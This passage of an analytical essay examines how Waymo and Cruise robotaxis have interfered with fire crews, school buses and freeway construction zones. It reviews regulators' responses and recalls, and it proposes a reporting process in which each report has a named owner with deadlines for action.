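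The companies also pointed to their work with first responders. Waymo reported, in slides published with those of Nicholson and colleagues, that it had trained 2,500 first responders, more than 900 of them in San Francisco. It also had a dedicated phone line for them and, in response to their feedback, had added a QR code for contacting the company quickly. Cruise described in-person training, videos and a plan for dealing with police and other responders, and it updated the plan at least once a year.

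City officials replied that the training did not address the current problems and that separate courses for each company were a burden. They asked for quicker exclusion zones around emergencies, better recognition of caution tape and cones, and faster communication. They also wanted emergency crews to help design and evaluate the improvements, and the companies to pay the city's costs. According to the city's slides, both companies attributed some of the sample incidents to errors by remote assistants.

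On 10 August 2023, three days after the hearing, the commission approved Waymo's service at all hours across the whole city, with no limit on fleet size. It approved a similar expansion for Cruise. The city's request quotes the commission as "concerned about potential risks, known and unknown", yet the approval did not require reports of interference with fire crews.

San Francisco was a party to the dispute, so its account presents the commission's reasoning unsympathetically. The commission had started work on new reporting requirements in May and had called the August hearing to discuss first responders. But it could have attached a reporting condition to the approval without delaying the service. The commission had learned about the hazards in detail through engagement, and it accepted the risk without arranging to measure it.

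### Electronic warnings and later rules

One proposed fix was to warn the cars electronically of active fire scenes. At the hearing, the company HAAS Alert presented a system that notifies nearby vehicles when an emergency vehicle is on scene. City officials suggested that companies use the public alerts the city already sent, such as one telling people to avoid a junction because of a fire. They also mentioned a data feed of planned street closures.

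A feed of planned closures can keep a taxi out of a street fair, but it will not include a fire that started five minutes ago. A fire alert can arrive in time, but someone has to find the junction it names and mark the closed area on the taxi's map.

California's two-minute rule for emergency zones took effect in July 2026, almost three years after San Francisco asked for quicker exclusion zones. The emergency response plans that Texas intends to require can specify who answers the phone, but the regulator also needs reports from the street to know whether the plans work. Some local governments have acted too. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) links to Newsweek's coverage of a crackdown on Waymo in San Diego.

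In a public letter on 8 July 2026, the federal regulator NHTSA (2026) described a "clear pattern" of interference with first responders over the previous several months, which it called a functional insufficiency and not an edge case. It had documented cars driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, or failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and cones. The agency planned to schedule meetings with developers by the end of the month.

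NHTSA's list closely resembles the one Nicholson gave in 2023. The letter includes no company names or incident counts, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether the rate had risen or fallen since then. But the letter does make it harder for a company to dismiss emergency scenes as too unusual to include in its hazard analysis.

### Testing a remedy in use

The school-bus recall shows why a company has to keep measuring after a fix. According to the report Waymo submitted to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on while children might still be crossing.

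The feature was older and had not caused this behaviour before. The hazard came from its interaction with the new prediction method, so testing either part alone could have missed it. A similar feature, added to keep the taxi from blocking the second fire engine, might make the taxi drive off while a firefighter is still crossing the road.

Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September. On 30 October, its Field Safety Committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule, and by 17 November all 3,067 affected cars had it. The company knew of 12 police citations linked to the behaviour, but no collisions.

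People in Austin were also counting incidents themselves. Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo about a letter that cited 19 incidents. She asked whether the company had stopped operating at the requested times, developed a fix or planned a recall. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo announced a recall in December but refused to suspend service around schools because it considered its fixes sufficient.

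On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, because most of the reported violations it had identified occurred after the remedy was in place.

That finding shows that the problem remained, but not that the fix had no effect, because the period after the fix was much longer than the two months before it. If a fleet illegally passed 20 buses in those two months and 30 in the next nine months of school, most violations would have come after the fix, even though the monthly rate had fallen from ten to about three. To measure the improvement properly, NHTSA needs to know how many stopped buses the cars encountered in each period.

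The later incidents may also have different causes. In the January 2026 case, where a remote assistant wrongly told a car that a bus had no active signals, the NTSB found that the car had been the first vehicle to stop. Six vehicles passed the bus, and the other five were ordinary passenger vehicles. The software fix may have worked as intended until the assistant's wrong answer led the car to pass the bus, which put the children at the same risk as a software failure would have.

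A company should therefore judge a fix by whether its cars still pass stopped buses, whatever the cause. Before releasing the fix, it could set a target such as no violations in the first 1,000 encounters. Meeting that target would give 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 0.3%. The company could check its own count against the school district's cameras. It could also agree in advance to keep its cars away from bus stops at school times if it misses the target.

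### Freeways and closed lanes in 2026

Waymo began offering public rides on freeways in November 2025. Within a year, its cars had repeatedly entered closed lanes and construction zones.

| Date in 2026 | Incidents | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six entries into planned construction zones in Phoenix, past ramp closure signs | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars detected and responded to closures |
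| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again and issued a recall; every car had new software by 29 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane incidents | Waymo later included these in a second recall |
| 9 November | Three more closed-lane incidents | California barred Waymo from freeways from 11 November; Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide |

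*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), another of Waymo's filings with NHTSA, describes the spring incidents. It attributes the behaviour to the cars failing to recognise the construction zone or giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The remedy included better recognition, lower speeds in suspected construction zones and more scope for remote assistants to help.

In November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Another tried to pass California Highway Patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), the California DMV called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working. The restriction on its freeway driving will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the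 problem. Paoletto reports that Waymo will have to prove its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes, and that it plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). One covers closed freeway lanes, where the company reported no collisions or injuries. The other covers junctions where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. The second recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Smoke could hide a firefighter in the same way.

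Rivers (2026), citing the recall documents in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that each recall appears to cover the entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The lower figure of 3,871 is from the earlier construction-zone recall. Waymo finished the hand-signal update on 6 November, before filing the recall. On 30 November, Rivers reported that Waymo still had no software fix for closed freeway lanes and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.

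None of the closed-lane incidents caused a crash, so Waymo's crash record does not reflect the risk to road workers, who rely on traffic staying out of closed lanes. With so few incidents, crash data cannot show whether a year without injuries was due to luck or to the cars' ability to brake for people.

### Why the hazard has persisted

San Francisco's experience in 2023 partly supports the explanation that companies and regulators ignored the reports, since the commission heard detailed evidence from the fire chief and imposed no duty to track interference. Waymo, however, seems to have acted quickly on individual reports of later incidents, while repeatedly underestimating the wider problem. After the Phoenix incidents it worked on freeway closures, but within a month its cars were driving between cones in California. Its Field Safety Committee met the day after seven cars entered the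 Bay Area construction zone, and it restricted freeway driving.

The problem is also technically hard. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, argues that driving is a social activity as well as a matter of following rules. His example is the rolling roadblock, in which a patrol car weaves across all the lanes to slow the traffic behind it. The first one he saw confused him, but he knew to stay back. Software has to recognise what the officer wants, decide whether that overrides the normal rules, and remember the instruction if the officer disappears from view. Waymo's filings also show that cars can break one safety rule while trying to obey another. They drove past school buses to avoid blocking them, and into construction zones partly to avoid other hazards.

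Fleet growth must account for some of the increase in reports. The recalls covered 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 and 4,488 in November 2026, so if each recall covered roughly the whole fleet, the fleet grew by nearly half. With more cars on the road, crews will encounter them more often even if each car drives as well as before.

But growth cannot explain why the same kind of failure returned after a remedy. Waymo's filing lists 13 freeway incidents in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and the later recall documents list 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The number of vehicles in the two recalls differs by only 16%. These counts are too rough to calculate a rate, because the filing mentions other, unlisted spring events, Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, and the distance driven on freeways is unknown. Still, a successful remedy should have produced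 a clearer drop.

Technical difficulty is probably the main reason the failures keep happening. Weak reporting helps explain why regulators took so long to act on them, and fleet growth has made the consequences more frequent. But a company can keep its cars away from a situation they cannot yet handle, as Waymo eventually did on freeways. This is harder with fires, which can start on any street, so companies need to learn of each fire quickly and have a reliable way to get their cars out.

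### A report that leads to an answer

A useful reporting channel for the taxi company would let a firefighter describe an incident in a minute or two, from the station after the fire. She would need to give only the time, the place, what the taxi did and what the crew needed it to do. Engineers could find the rest in the car's recordings. Dispatchers should be able to file reports too, since they know when a crew arrived late. A single form for every robotaxi company would spare crews the kind of duplication that San Francisco complained about in their training.

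Each report also needs an owner, a named person with the authority to restrict where the taxis drive. A customer service employee who reads the report may be able to refund a fare but not close a street to the fleet. The owner should be able to order a restriction without prior approval from the managers responsible for revenue.

Deadlines should reflect how soon an incident could happen again. Every taxi with the same software might drive over a hose tonight, so the owner should decide within a day whether to restrict the fleet. Waymo's response in May shows that a company can act this quickly. Finding the cause takes longer, but 30 days is a reasonable limit for a first explanation. In the school-bus case, 38 days passed between the first known incident and the decision to release a fix, partly because Waymo realised only later that this incident was the first.

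The company should then publish its answer. A short entry might read:

*Report 14. A taxi stopped on a fire hose for six minutes. The software had classed the hose as a speed bump, and the commander had no phone. We have closed streets with active fires to our taxis and given dispatch a direct line. We will test new detection software with the fire service by 1 June. Until then, taxis will not use streets too narrow for an engine to pass.*

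Some reports will be mistaken, and a company may worry that publishing them will invite lawsuits. It can check reports against its recordings first and leave out sensitive technical details. It should still publish how many reports it rejected and why, and let the crew dispute those decisions. Otherwise, a fire service can't tell whether the company fixed a problem or just closed the report.
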